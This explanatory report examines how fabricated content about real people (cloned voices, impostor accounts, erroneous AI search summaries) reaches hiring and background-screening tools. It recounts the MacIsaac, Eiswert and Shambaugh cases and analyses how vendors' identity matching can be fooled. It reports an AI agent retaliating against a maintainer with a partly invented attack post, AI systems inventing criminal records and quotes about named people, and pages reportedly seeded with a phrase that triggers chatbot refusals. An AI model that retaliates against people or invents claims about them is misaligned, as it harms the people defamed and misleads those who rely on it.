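# Fabricated content about people in automated hiring and background checks

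## What is automated vetting, and what counts as fabricated content about a person?

Automated vetting is the use of software to collect, classify, summarise or score information about a person to inform a decision about them. Suppose a nurse applies to a hospital, and the hospital's software finds a fabricated video of her mocking a patient. Nobody asks her about the video, and she does not get the job.

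This kind of software is called an automated vetting system, or a screening tool when the person being vetted is a job candidate. Screening tools vary considerably in what they read, so fabricated content can reach some more easily than others.

### The tools

Résumé matching and scoring systems compare an applicant's history with a job's requirements. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) trace these systems from early recommenders that paired people with jobs, through ranked lists and neural networks trained on past applications, to recruiting agents. These agents search with tools and choose their next step based on what they find. Some of the newer systems use the open web.

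A matching tool that reads only the application will never encounter fabricated content posted about the applicant elsewhere. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an employer's tool also draws on other sources. Daniel Cohen, a lawyer who represents consumers, writes in Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law. What Employers Must Know* (2026) that many platforms combine employment history with online profiles, public records and other third-party data before producing a score. Plaintiffs in California allege that one of them, Eightfold, scraped data on more than a billion workers. Eightfold denies the allegations, and the case was still pending in April 2026.

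Social-media screening tools search for candidates' public posts. When the vendor Ferretly (2019) launched its product, it advertised a report within about 30 minutes that flagged text and images under 12 risk classes, including hate speech, violence, self-harm and drug or alcohol images. *Employers Turn to AI to Screen Candidates' Social Media*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes tools that also infer personality traits, such as teamwork or adaptability, from a candidate's language. An adverse finding is an item in a screening report that counts against the candidate.

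Criminal and public-record checks search court files and similar records for the applicant's name. A fake video has no obvious way into a court index. Cohen describes more mundane errors, such as the "mixed file", in which someone else's record ends up in the applicant's report.

General chatbots and AI search summaries weren't designed for vetting, but a recruiter can type a name into one and get a short biography in seconds. In February 2026, an AI agent published a hostile article about the software engineer Scott Shambaugh. PC Gamer quotes him wondering whether the HR department at his next job would ask ChatGPT about his application, and whether the chatbot would find the article and side with it.

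The same methods are also used outside hiring. Landlords buy screening reports on prospective tenants, rental platforms vet hosts, and casting teams and sponsors check the online records of performers and creators. A fake may harm a performer or creator more than an ordinary job applicant, because their reputation is a large part of what the client pays for. Employer surveys do not include these uses, so the adoption figures below cover only hiring.

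### How many employers use them

Results from recent surveys differ by roughly a factor of three. SHRM, an association of HR professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025. The other figures come from companies that sell background screening (iprospectcheck, *The 2026 State of Screening Report*, 2026), résumé software (Resume Genius, 2026) and hiring software (Hirevue, *2026 AI in Hiring Report*, 2026).

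| Survey | Respondents | Any AI use | Résumé screening | Background checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHRM | HR professionals (1,908 in the main text, 1,722 in the methodology) | 39% in HR, 27% in recruiting | no figure | no figure |
| iprospectcheck | 1,500 US managers and owners | 31.6% in hiring | 15.8% | 7.9% |
| Resume Genius | US hiring staff (1,500 in the main text, 1,000 in the methodology) | 87% in recruitment | 58% | 35% |
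| Hirevue | over 3,100 hiring managers worldwide | 77% of HR teams, weekly or daily | no figure | no figure |

Part of the gap comes from wording. Resume Genius counts any use at any stage, so a manager who has a chatbot draft the job advert is in the 87%. Part comes from the sample, because 43.7% of iprospectcheck's respondents work in companies with fewer than 50 people. SHRM found AI in the HR functions of 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. SHRM's 27% is probably the best single estimate for recruiting across organisations of all sizes, but the odds are probably higher for someone applying to a very large company.

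Background checks are far more common than the use of AI in them. In iprospectcheck's survey, 59.5% of employers check every candidate before hiring. Cohen says more than 95% of US employers run background checks, but gives no source. Both figures could be right, because Cohen's includes employers that check only some candidates and iprospectcheck's does not.

The most commonly cited figure for social-media screening is 70%. Fisher Phillips writes that roughly 70% of employers "now" screen applicants' profiles. Central Washington University's *The job you just lost was decided before you even applied* (May 2026), a careers-service post, repeats the figure and adds that 57% of those employers found something that made them reject a candidate.

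Both numbers come from a survey that the job site CareerBuilder commissioned in 2018. The Harris Poll surveyed more than 1,000 hiring and HR managers online between April 4 and May 1, according to Security Magazine's *70 Percent Of Employers Check Candidates' Social Media Profiles*. The figure is therefore more than eight years old. CareerBuilder described it as level with the year before, when its survey had also produced 70%, according to CareerBuilder's *7 in 10 Employers Research Job Candidates Online*. That earlier survey reached 2,380 managers in February and March 2017, as Human Resources Director's *All-time high* reported. The vendor's own accounts differ because both surveys produced the same figure. The 2019 launch release credits the 2018 survey, while Ferretly's *The most-quoted statistic about online conduct and hiring is nine years old* (2026) dates the number to early 2017.

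Ferretly adds that nobody has run a major employer study focused on social-media background checks since 2020. This seems to conflict with a later Harris Poll, published in Express Employment Professionals' *Social Media Integral to Recruiting as Most Businesses Use It* (2023), which again found that 70% of companies researched candidates on social media, though only 17% researched every candidate.

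The 70% figure is old, but the bigger problem is that it doesn't show how many employers use software to check candidates' profiles. CareerBuilder asked whether employers look at the profiles, so a manager scrolling through Instagram on a phone counts as a yes. The 57% is a share of the employers who look, or about 40% of all employers.

iprospectcheck's 2026 survey comes closer to measuring automated screening. It found that 22.3% of companies use a formal provider for social-media checks, 12.1% have HR do them informally, and 37.6% do not check. Social-media findings had changed a hiring decision at 24.2% of companies. Even the 22.3% may overstate the use of software, because a formal provider can employ human readers.

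The main gap in the data is how often employers ask a chatbot about a named candidate. Resume Genius's list of the nine most common uses of AI in hiring does not include this, though some of these look-ups may be counted in the 35% for background checks. The closest older figure is from CareerBuilder, which found in 2018 that 66% of employers used search engines to research candidates.

### What counts as fabricated content

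Fabricated content is material that falsely attributes words, acts or a record to a real person, regardless of who or what made it. This includes a forgery made with a photo editor, but not a cover letter that an applicant had ChatGPT polish.

Deepfakes are the best-known kind of fabricated content about a person. A deepfake is synthetic media (images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or altered) that realistically shows or voices a real person doing or saying something they did not. The nurse's video is a deepfake, and so is a recording of a cloned voice.

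Someone can impersonate a candidate without AI by opening a profile under the candidate's name and photograph and writing as them. The account can have a real user, real posts and a real history of activity, even though the identity it presents is false.

AI systems also write articles and posts about people. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes how an agent attacked him in an article after he rejected code it had submitted to a software library. Such an article is not fabricated content merely because an AI wrote it. Shambaugh did reject the code, and a hostile opinion about that decision is not a fabrication, but an invented act or quotation would be.

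Forged screenshots are easy to make, and a reader who sees only an image of a private conversation has no account to visit or link to follow. In *AI deepfakes are testing HR's ability to spot fake evidence*, Dunham (2026) quotes the employment lawyer Tracey Diamond, who had recently handled a workplace investigation involving falsified communications. Diamond did not know whether the employee had used AI to make them. She said her firm is not seeing much of this yet.

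A model can also generate false statements about a person without anyone setting out to forge them. When the news site Ars Technica covered Shambaugh's story, its article attributed sentences to his blog that he had never written, and the site later admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh guesses that a chatbot could not open the blog, which blocks AI scrapers, and made up plausible lines instead. When such a statement first appears in a chatbot's answer, there is no post to take down. In this case it was then published in a news article, and until Ars Technica withdrew the piece, any tool searching for his name could have found the invented quotes published by a respected outlet.

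### What does not count

Fisher Phillips groups impersonation, deepfakes, wrong-person matches and stale posts as causes of false positives in social-media screening. They look alike to the employer, but the candidate has to prove something different in each case.

When a screening report attributes a namesake's genuine post to the candidate, the mistake lies in identity matching, the step of deciding whether an account, post or record belongs to the person being screened. The candidate needs to show only that someone else wrote the post, not that it is fake. A useful test for fabricated content is whether the item, read without the screening report, makes a false claim about the candidate. A namesake's angry post makes no such claim. If a chatbot includes the namesake's conviction in a biography of the candidate, the resulting sentence counts as fabricated content even though the conviction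 is real, because it falsely attributes that conviction to the candidate.

An old post that the candidate wrote is not fabricated, however embarrassing it is. Disputes about such posts concern their relevance or whether they should still appear. Authentic material that its author disowns is not fabricated either. Diamond points out that employees accused of real misconduct can now claim that genuine evidence was manipulated, so a candidate's denial cannot settle whether content is fabricated.

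In applicant fraud, applicants fake their own identity to deceive the employer for their own gain, whereas fabricated content harms the candidate, usually without their knowledge. Employers hear far more about applicant fraud. In a survey of 3,000 candidates by the research firm Gartner (2025), 6% admitted to interview fraud, meaning that they had posed as someone else or had someone pose as them. Gartner also forecasts that one in four candidate profiles worldwide will be fake by 2028. *Job applicants are using deepfake AI to trick recruiters* (Morse, 2025) reports that the security company Pindrop advertised a developer job and found fake identities behind roughly 100 of 827 applications. In Human Resources Director's *She beat 261 applicants for the job. She wasn't real*, a researcher's invented candidate passes an AI screening round and gets the job offer.

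None of these numbers measures how often someone fakes material about a real candidate, but people cite them as if they did. Ferretly, for example, uses Gartner's forecast to argue for better research on social-media checks. The two problems overlap when an impostor applies under a real person's name, which can leave that person with a work history, or a dismissal, that is not theirs.

### Two hard examples

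Suppose that a comedian publishes a deepfake of a local politician and labels it, plainly, as parody. The politician later applies for a job. A viewer who sees the label does not come away believing that the politician said those things, so the video as published attributes nothing to them and falls outside the definition. Now suppose that a screening tool saves the clip, or a transcript of it, and loses the label. The copy does attribute the words to the politician, and the copy is fabricated content. The comedian has done nothing new in the meantime. (A parody that the candidate posted is a simpler matter. It is their own post, and a tool that takes it literally has misread it.)

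An edited clip can be fabricated content even if no AI was used. If a manager says on camera, "I would never turn someone down because of their religion", and an editor cuts the word "never", the remaining words are all in the manager's own voice, but the manager didn't make the resulting statement. Shortening a recording doesn't by itself make it fabricated. That depends on whether the full recording contradicts what the clip conveys, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree about a clip that stops just before an important qualification.

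### Who is involved

The candidate is the person the material is about, and is often the last to see it. The employer makes the decision and either searches for information itself or buys a report from a screening company.

In the United States, that choice has legal consequences. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) governs third-party reports used for employment, credit and similar decisions. A business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on people to supply such reports is a consumer reporting agency. Fisher Phillips warns that a vendor's report on a candidate's character or reputation can trigger the Act's duties, including getting written permission beforehand and providing a copy of the report before any rejection. If an HR manager runs the same search by hand, no third party is involved, and the candidate may never learn that there was anything to dispute. European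 and UK data-protection law instead places its main duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data are used. The controller is normally the employer, and sometimes also the screening company.

Two other parties are involved: the platform, which hosts the account, video or article and can label or remove it, and the model provider, which supplies the AI system that made the fake, summarised it or invented it outright. One company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, hosts videos on YouTube, ranks them in its search engine and summarises the results with its own models.

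## Has fabricated material already cost people work?

Yes. A Canadian musician lost a concert in December 2025 because of an AI-written search summary, and a Maryland school principal lost his post in 2024 because of a recording made with a cloned voice. The principal's deputy says the recording led her to change jobs too. The software engineer Scott Shambaugh is not known to have lost any work, but an AI agent's attack on him reached the first page of Google's results for his name within a day.

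None of the four was applying for a job at the time, and none of the published accounts involves a screening company's report. The cases are therefore better evidence of how organisations react to damaging material than of how often screening tools find it.

### Ashley MacIsaac

Ashley MacIsaac is a fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, who became well known in Canada in the 1990s. He had offered to headline a concert on December 19, 2025 at Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, but the council cancelled. In Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him*, MacIsaac recalls the chief telling him, "We can't have you in our community due to your past criminal convictions." He had no idea what the chief was talking about.

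The convictions came from Google's AI Overview, a summary that often appears at the top of the search results. MacIsaac said in his later lawsuit that the summary listed convictions for sexual assault, internet luring involving a child and assault causing bodily harm, and said he was on the national sex offender registry, according to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*. His first account, in The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), gave a slightly different list of offences. He may have misremembered, but Google says it changes these summaries frequently, so people who searched a day apart may have read different text.

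The Overview attached another man's real convictions to MacIsaac, the fiddler. MacIsaac says it drew on online articles about someone in Atlantic Canada with the same surname, and Godin, in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation*, places that man in Newfoundland.

According to MacIsaac's court filing, as described in National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026), community members read the summary and complained, and their complaints led to the cancellation. The council dropped him even though he was giving the concert to support Indigenous people in a dispute with the provincial government over their rights. If the council had opened the articles behind the summary, it would probably have seen that they were about a different man.

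The council apologised publicly when it learned of the mistake. In its statement, which Godin reprints, it blamed "incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search" and called the affair a case of mistaken identity. By December 23 the Canadian Press had reported the error and the apology. The date of the concert had passed by then, but MacIsaac said he would come and play when the timing was right. He also said he was frightened when he performed elsewhere a few days after learning of the summary.

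It is less clear how Google responded to MacIsaac himself. A spokesperson pointed out that the false statements no longer appeared in the Overview. In December MacIsaac said that the company had apologised to him, but in the claim he filed in February 2026 he said that it never had. Perhaps he had first taken Google's public statement for an apology. He sought $1.5 million, arguing that Google is responsible for what its software publishes, but dropped the case on July 29, before any court had tested the allegations. Ridder (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that the notice gives no reason and that neither side answered questions about it.

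Even after the correction, according to National Post, searches that included MacIsaac's name in May 2026 still produced Overviews that mentioned the errors, and a search for the Newfoundland man's offences brought up a warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician. A warning is much better than the original claim, but a stranger who looks up MacIsaac may still read about sex crimes first.

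### Eric Eiswert

On January 17, 2024, an audio clip began to circulate in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks in private. A man who worked for Eiswert had made the recording to discredit him, whereas nobody meant to harm MacIsaac. The clip was shared by an Instagram account that covers crime and had 261,000 followers at the time of the later court case. Eiswert had worked in the county for 27 years.

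The best account of how the clip was made is the statement of facts that a prosecutor read in court in April 2025, which *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) summarises. Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, had paid for a subscription to a voice-cloning website and uploaded a recording of a private conversation he had with Eiswert in the principal's office in 2023. Someone then edited the result and added background noise to make it more convincing. An email account that police tied to Darien sent the clip to two teachers under the subject line "Pikesville Principal — Disturbing Recording", and it was on social media about half an hour later.

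Eiswert had recently talked to Darien about not renewing his contract. Police also reported that Eiswert had started investigating improper payments from Darien to his roommate, a school coach, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news site.

Detectives interviewed Eiswert the day the clip came out. He told them he had never said those things, that he believed AI had produced the recording, and that he suspected Darien. He was right on all three points, but showing it took months. Police arrested Darien more than three months later. Investigators needed nine months to get into Darien's phone, where they found that he had searched for "AI Voice Cloning". Catalin Grigoras, who directs the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver, analysed the clip and found traces of AI-generated content.

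The school system removed Eiswert from Pikesville immediately, according to the statement of facts, while callers swamped the school's front desk and staff said they felt unsafe. The district could defend the move as a safety measure, since Eiswert was receiving threats and police had to increase their presence at the school, but it still removed him from his post because of an unverified file.

What the district knew at the time is in dispute. Eiswert sued it on January 7, 2025, alleging that it removed him even though his union had passed on forensic experts' findings, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. The experts had called the audio deceptive and "possibly entirely fabricated using AI tools". If the removal was as immediate as the prosecutor said, an expert opinion is unlikely to have arrived first. Eiswert's complaint that the school system did nothing to correct the record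 while his reputation collapsed is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the order of events. Even so, a cautious official could have read the experts' "possibly" as a reason to keep waiting.

In April 2025, Darien entered an Alford plea to one count of disturbing school operations, which means he accepted that prosecutors could prove their case but did not admit guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail. Eiswert and the school system settled later in 2025 on terms that neither has made public.

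Eiswert is now the principal of a middle school in the same county. He kept his career but lost his previous job, and he told reporters he was still slowly rebuilding. The judge said a good part of the community would always see him differently, even though he plainly had not made the recording.

The Banner found that Darien had made at least 29 false claims on four job applications, including on résumés he gave the school district. Eiswert accused the district of negligence in hiring Darien. The district had missed ordinary applicant fraud and then acted on a fake about a genuine employee. Better checks on job applicants would have helped only with the fraud.

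### Kathryn Albert

In the clip, the cloned voice says, "Kathy, I'm done." Listeners took "Kathy" to be Kathryn Albert, the assistant principal. She does not speak in the recording, but it portrays her boss as a bigot who confided in her. Because of this, parents and students called her racist, and others demanded her resignation.

This is her own account, from a lawsuit she filed on June 1, 2026 against Darien, the school system and several current and former officials. The Banner reports that she describes online threats, therapy, and security cameras around her home. In June 2024 she moved to another school to supervise online learning and "get out of the public eye". Like Eiswert, she says the district failed to correct the record when it had proof that the recording was fake.

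Albert's complaint alleges that the top search results for her name are references to the clip, more than two years after it appeared and more than a year after Darien's conviction. If so, an employer who looks her up will see the scandal before her work. Many of those results may be news stories explaining that the recording was fake, and an employer who reads them would sympathize with her, but one who skims the headlines might remember only that her name appeared in them.

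Albert's position is also awkward because nobody cloned her voice. Eiswert can point to a forensic report showing that the voice is not his, but Albert has to explain that the conversation never took place and why people thought she was in it.

### Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python. In February 2026 he rejected the AI agent's submission because the project requires a human to be involved in any new code. The next morning he found that the agent had replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, calling him hypocritical, prejudiced against AI, and motivated by fear and ego.

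The software had more independence here than in the other cases, though how much is uncertain. According to the activity log Shambaugh obtained, the account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the post went up eight hours in. No person could have steered the agent the whole time, but someone could have stepped in for the hour or two that mattered. The operator later came forward anonymously and claimed to have been hands-off throughout, which Shambaugh considers more likely than not.

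The post is a borderline example of fabricated content. In WTOP's *Are you ready for AI to defame you online* (2026), Shambaugh said the agent had mixed personal information from the internet with things it had made up. But he told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he did not consider the result libellous. The untrue parts were not seriously damaging, and some of the damaging parts were technically true, because he had turned the agent away for not being human. A reader who thought a person had written the post would have taken the rejection as proof of bigotry.

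Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to his own account or the full discussion of the code. This is his informal count of comments about himself, but the pattern is plausible, and it matters for vetting because a recruiter who finds only the attack is in the same position as those commenters.

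Shambaugh, who worried about HR departments asking chatbots about him, has also asked several chatbots to research the affair. Their safety filters often cut the conversation short. Two readers of his blog suggested that this happened because people had filled the agent's pages with a test phrase that makes Anthropic's Claude refuse to continue. If so, we can learn little from the refusals about how a chatbot would normally answer a recruiter.

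He thinks he got off lightly because he was unusually well prepared. He knew he was dealing with an AI agent, so he wasn't afraid of a stalker, and he had already removed his personal details from data brokers' files. He also had hours free that day to write a reply, which soon circulated alongside the attack.

When Ars Technica withdrew an article containing invented quotes from Shambaugh, it said in a notice that the story had not met its standards. Some readers concluded that the whole episode was untrue, and Shambaugh asked the site to state the actual reason for the withdrawal.

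### Why a rejected applicant would rarely find out

Each of these people learned about the material almost at once. A chief wrote to MacIsaac, police interviewed Eiswert on the first day, and the agent itself sent Shambaugh the link. Albert almost certainly knew about the clip, since it was widely discussed in the county.

Suppose a commercial screening report contained a deepfake and the employer rejected the candidate because of it. For the public to hear about it, the candidate would have to learn that the report existed, get a copy, recognise the item as a fake about them, prove that it was fake, and establish that it was the reason for the rejection. They would also have to be willing to tell the story under their own name, which would repeat the accusation to every future employer who searches for them. US law requires notice in some of these situations, but in others the candidate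 may receive only a polite email. Such cases could be fairly common without reaching a newspaper, so the lack of press reports is weak evidence that they don't happen.

The evidence can also disappear. A forged recording usually leaves a file behind, as the Pikesville clip did, but an AI summary may be different the next day. The false statements about MacIsaac had gone from the Overview by the time reporters asked about him. He could still show what had happened because the First Nation admitted it in writing. Few employers would admit in writing that they had rejected someone over a chatbot's mistake.

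The people in these cases also had more help than most. MacIsaac is famous enough that lawyers around the world offered to represent him. He told National Post that he sued partly for people without his profile, the "Joe Smith" whom nobody would write about. Eiswert had help from a union, a police investigation and a university forensics laboratory. An applicant for a warehouse job who suspects that something online is counting against them would struggle to get any of this help.

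The courts have not filled the gap either. MacIsaac's suit ended without a hearing on its merits and Eiswert's with a confidential settlement, so neither produced a ruling on whether an organisation acted reasonably in trusting the material it saw. Public incident lists are little better, since they tend to start from news coverage. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, lists MacIsaac's case in its AI incident monitor as *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation*, with press articles attached and a summary labelled as AI-generated.

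The missing cases are hard to find in employer surveys. When iprospectcheck counted the companies where social-media findings had changed a hiring decision, it didn't separate true findings from false ones. An employer who rejected someone over a convincing fake would think the check had worked.

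## How does a screening tool turn online posts into a finding about a candidate?

A social-media screening tool looks for accounts that seem to belong to the candidate, collects their public content, and sorts it into categories such as threats or drugs. Anything that fits a category goes into a report for the employer. Ferretly and its competitor Fama both publish guides to how their products do this, and neither guide includes a step for checking whether a post is genuine.

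A former colleague of the nurse could open a public Instagram account under the nurse's name, with her town, her current hospital and the photo from her LinkedIn page. The colleague could then post a short video in which a clone of the nurse's voice swears and mocks a patient's weight over a still picture.

### Finding the accounts

The employer starts by entering what it knows about the candidate. Ferretly's *Understanding Subjects* lists aliases, addresses, phone number, email, employer, schools, age and any known social-media accounts. According to Fama, a growing number of US states restrict employers from asking candidates for their handles, so screening companies have to find the accounts themselves. The restriction protects candidates' privacy, but it also means the nurse may have no chance to say which accounts are hers. If she could, and the employer looked only at those, the impostor's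 account would not come up.

Ferretly's search takes about ten minutes and combines paid data, its own database of more than a billion profiles, searches on each platform and face comparison. The software automatically attaches high-confidence profiles to the candidate and leaves the customer to accept or reject the others. Ferretly's *What subject identifiers are* gives a confidence weight for each matching detail. The last column of this table is an assessment of how easily an impostor could supply the same detail.

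| Detail that matches | Weight | Could an impostor supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Photo similar to one on an account already accepted | 80% | Yes, by copying the photo |
| Email or phone number | 75% each | Only if they know it and can attach it to the profile |
| Name, if fewer than five accounts found on the platform share it | 50% | Yes |
| Name, if more common | 30% | Yes |
| Location, employer, college or high school | 25% each | Yes |
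| Username identical to one on an accepted account | 25% | Yes, if it is still free on that platform |
| Handle listed in a paid source or Ferretly's database | 15% | Not directly |

The guide doesn't explain how the weights combine or how high a score must be for automatic acceptance, but it does say that more matches generally mean more confidence. An impostor's account could therefore score higher than the real one. The nurse's real Instagram account might show her dog and mention no employer, so it would match only on name and town, while the impostor's would also match on photo and employer. Her own account could still score higher if her email address were linked to it, but the tool scores each account separately and could accept both. If her account is private, the tool can read only the impostor's posts.

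Accepting one account also makes a tool more likely to accept others. Ferretly gives a 95% weight to a related profile found through an account it has already validated, and it compares photos and usernames with those on accepted accounts. If the nurse's impostor opens a second account on another platform with the same photo and username, the first fake, once accepted, becomes evidence that the second account belongs to the nurse.

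Fama uses a simpler rule and includes an account only if three identifiers match. The company says that when it matched on two, more than 32% of the profiles belonged to the wrong person, compared with under 1% when it matched on three. It gives the example of a Bob Johnson in Scottsdale, Arizona, whose name and city match more than 40 people on LinkedIn alone. These are Fama's own figures, given without a sample size or method, and its accuracy claims vary. The same page puts the accuracy of its profile results above 99%, while Fama's *Best Social Media Background Check* advertises a match accuracy of "95%+". It is still believable that a third identifier reduces errors, but the nurse's impostor would pass the test because the account has her name, town and employer, as well as a photo.

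### Why accurate matching doesn't stop an impostor

*On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks* (Goga, Loiseau and colleagues, 2015) tested how well software could recognise one person's accounts on different networks from public details. On a small random sample of Twitter and Facebook profiles, the software found over 90% of the true matches, and at least 95% of the matches it reported were correct. In a test designed to reflect the whole of Facebook, it found only 19% at the same level of correctness. Human workers found 40% under similar conditions.

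The drop occurs because strangers' accounts far outnumber true matches. If a tool recognises 90% of true matches and wrongly accepts 1% of other accounts, then from 1,000 true matches and 999,000 other accounts it returns 900 correct accounts and 9,990 wrong ones.

Today's tools can also compare faces and use the candidate's email address, among other things, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about Ferretly or Fama. The study's analysis of what makes a detail useful is more relevant today. People must fill the detail in and give the same answer on each site, few strangers should share it, and it should be hard for an impostor to copy. The researchers call this last property non-impersonability and define it as the probability that even the closest copy falls short of the tool's threshold. They note that names and profile photos are easier to copy than friends.

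One formula for how well a detail separates a person from everyone else is D × (1 − p + n × p). D is the probability that no other account would be mistaken for the person's when nobody is impersonating them, p is the probability that somebody is, and n is the detail's non-impersonability, which is close to 0 if the detail is easy to copy. If n is 0 and one candidate in a thousand has an impostor, the result is 0.999 × D, almost the same as D. A vendor could therefore accept nearly every competent impostor and still truthfully report that under 1% of its matches are wrong, even though the error rate for candidates with impostors is close to 100%.

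Identity matching can only check whether an account looks like the candidate's. If the account belongs to a namesake, one more identifier will usually show that it isn't the candidate's. An impostor copies the candidate's details deliberately, so each extra copied identifier raises the tool's confidence in the match. Matching details, however many, cannot establish whether the nurse opened the account or ever said those words.

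Criminal-record checks go wrong mostly by confusing people who share a name. A court has produced the record, so the main thing left to establish is whose it is. Ferretly's 2022 page *Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) Compliance* treats convictions in a report that belong to someone with a different middle name or date of birth as a warning sign. Comparing more details fixes that kind of mistake. Someone could also create a false record by giving the nurse's name when arrested, but opening an Instagram account in that name is much easier.

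### From posts to flags

Once the tool has a set of accounts, it collects their public content. Fama says it scans more than 10,000 sources and never reads private accounts, so a fake that circulates only in a closed group would not reach the report. For hiring in the United States, both vendors look back seven years. That limit can exclude posts from a candidate's teenage years, but it is unlikely to exclude a cloned voice, which is almost certainly recent.

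A screening tool can also find material through a web search, which doesn't depend on the candidate's accounts. Ferretly's *Web/News Search* describes a scan that returns the 30 most relevant articles, including blogs, forums and review sites. The scan rates each as High, Medium or Low confidence according to how many details, such as name, employer and location, match the candidate. An article rated High is very probably about the right person, but it could be entirely false. Unlike a fake on a social network, which has to pass as the candidate's own account, a fake article only has to be about them. The clip of Eric Eiswert's cloned voice appeared on somebody else's Instagram account, so a screen of his own accounts would probably have missed it, but a web search could have found the news coverage. The AI agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh was a public blog post that named him, which is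 the kind of page these searches cover.

The tool then classifies the posts. Ferretly's *Behavioral Attributes* defines 13 categories, including threats, prejudice, profanity, nudity and drug images, and customers can add up to 500 keywords. The software flags a post when its confidence that the post fits at least one category passes a threshold. Fama uses eight categories, which *Fama*, from the background-check company Asurint, lists as harassment, intolerance, sex, violence, threats, crime, cannabis and other drugs. Asurint sells Fama's screening as part of its own reports.

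Ferretly analyses a video's images frame by frame and transcribes the speech, according to its *Adjust Video Flags*. The frames of the nurse's clip are harmless, but the transcript contains the insult and would read the same whether the voice was real or cloned. Ferretly's definition of "disparaging" covers derogatory statements about someone's weight, so the clip should get that flag, and the swearing could add one for profanity.

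This step stops some fakes, because the software flags only posts that fall into one of its categories. If the impostor faked a post of the nurse boasting about leaving work early, the software might well not flag it. But anyone who forges a clip to ruin her will probably choose something offensive, which the classifiers are designed to detect.

The accuracy figure for this stage is again the vendor's own. In a press release reprinted in Recruiting Headlines' *Fama Becomes the First to Screen YouTube for Misconduct at Scale*, Fama says it is "more than 95% accurate" across its eight categories. The figure concerns whether a post contains, say, harassment, so a harassment flag on the nurse's clip would count as correct.

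### What the human reviewers look for

According to Fama's *How Does a Social Media Background Check Work?*, the company's trained analysts check every flagged item for tone, context and relevance. Ferretly's analysts are optional, and without them the employer's own staff do the reviewing. Ferretly's *Redressing Posts* lists the review tasks as removing false flags, correcting categories, adjusting sentiment scores, deleting irrelevant articles and handling flags on images and video, but does not include checking whether a recording is real.

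A reviewer who found the nurse's voice odd could delete the flag. But the reviewer's task is to decide whether the words are disparaging, and these words are, so there is little reason to wonder whether the speaker exists.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, lists consumer reporting companies. Its entry for the company, *Fama Technologies*, quotes a stronger promise that analysts who can recognise parody and sarcasm ensure that "nothing is misinterpreted or falsely attributed to an employment candidate". Recognising sarcasm helps analysts avoid misinterpretation but not false attribution, because it does not show who posted the clip.

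### Do any vendors check for fakes?

In describing these steps, neither Ferretly nor Fama mentions using a detector (software that estimates from the content itself whether it is synthetic) or reading provenance signals (evidence of where a file or post came from, such as signed metadata or a platform's AI label). They might do either without advertising it, but that seems unlikely. Ferretly's *A Panoramic View of Your Candidate’s Digital Footprint* includes a table, dated April 2026, that compares its product with Fama's and others on video analysis, languages, pricing and even training materials. The table has no row for authenticity, which Ferretly would surely have included if its product could spot deepfakes.

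Fama's *How to Dispute Inaccurate Information in a Report* describes the closest thing to a check. When someone disputes a report, Fama confirms that three identifiers matched and looks for "clear signs of fake accounts", such as misspelled names, location discrepancies, few followers and poor-quality images. If the profile isn't the candidate's, the company removes it along with its posts. It tries to settle disputes within one business day. Analysts may well notice the same signs during an ordinary screen, but the guide describes looking for them only "in times of disputes", so the nurse would first have to see the report and object.

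These signs would expose a hasty impostor, but not one who spells the candidate's name correctly, copies a sharp photo and spends a few weeks collecting followers. Many real people also have few followers and a blurry photo.

*Social Media Background Checks*, from Care Check, a British company that handles criminal-record checks, says screening can help detect deepfakes because the accounts behind them tend to look suspicious, with no posts or followers or only generic information. It also suggests watching whether the person in a video blinks, which doesn't help with a cloned voice over a still picture. It focuses mainly on people who use deepfakes to get into a company, and does not discuss employees or candidates whose face or voice someone else has copied.

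Fama's marketing also overlooks content faked by someone other than the candidate. The company tells employers that candidates can have ChatGPT write a résumé and can fake an interview, but that their online behaviour is "harder to fake". This is a fair point about candidates who want to look better than they are, since inventing years of friendly posts takes a lot of work. But someone else can make a candidate look bad with one account and one clip. An employer who accepts the marketing may trust the clip more than the nurse's interview answers.

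### What the employer sees

Fama's report shows flagged material as labelled screenshots on a timeline. A screenshot of the nurse's clip would preserve the offensive caption and her photo, but the reader would have to open the account to see that it is three weeks old.

Ferretly also offers a separate *Subject Profile Report*, which lists the details that matched for each account and, where the platform provides them, follower and post counts. An attentive reader might notice that the nurse appears to have one Instagram account with 900 posts and another with four. This is probably the best chance in the process to catch the impostor, but only if someone at the hospital reads the report and treats the second account as a reason for doubt.

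Ferretly's software can score a person from 0 to 1,000, based on the share of their posts that it flagged and their average sentiment, and can estimate their personality. Ferretly bars the score and the personality estimate from hiring reports in the United States, partly because candidates cannot easily verify or dispute them. A cloned voice is also hard to dispute. The nurse can say that the recording is fake, but she has no original to compare it with because the conversation never happened.

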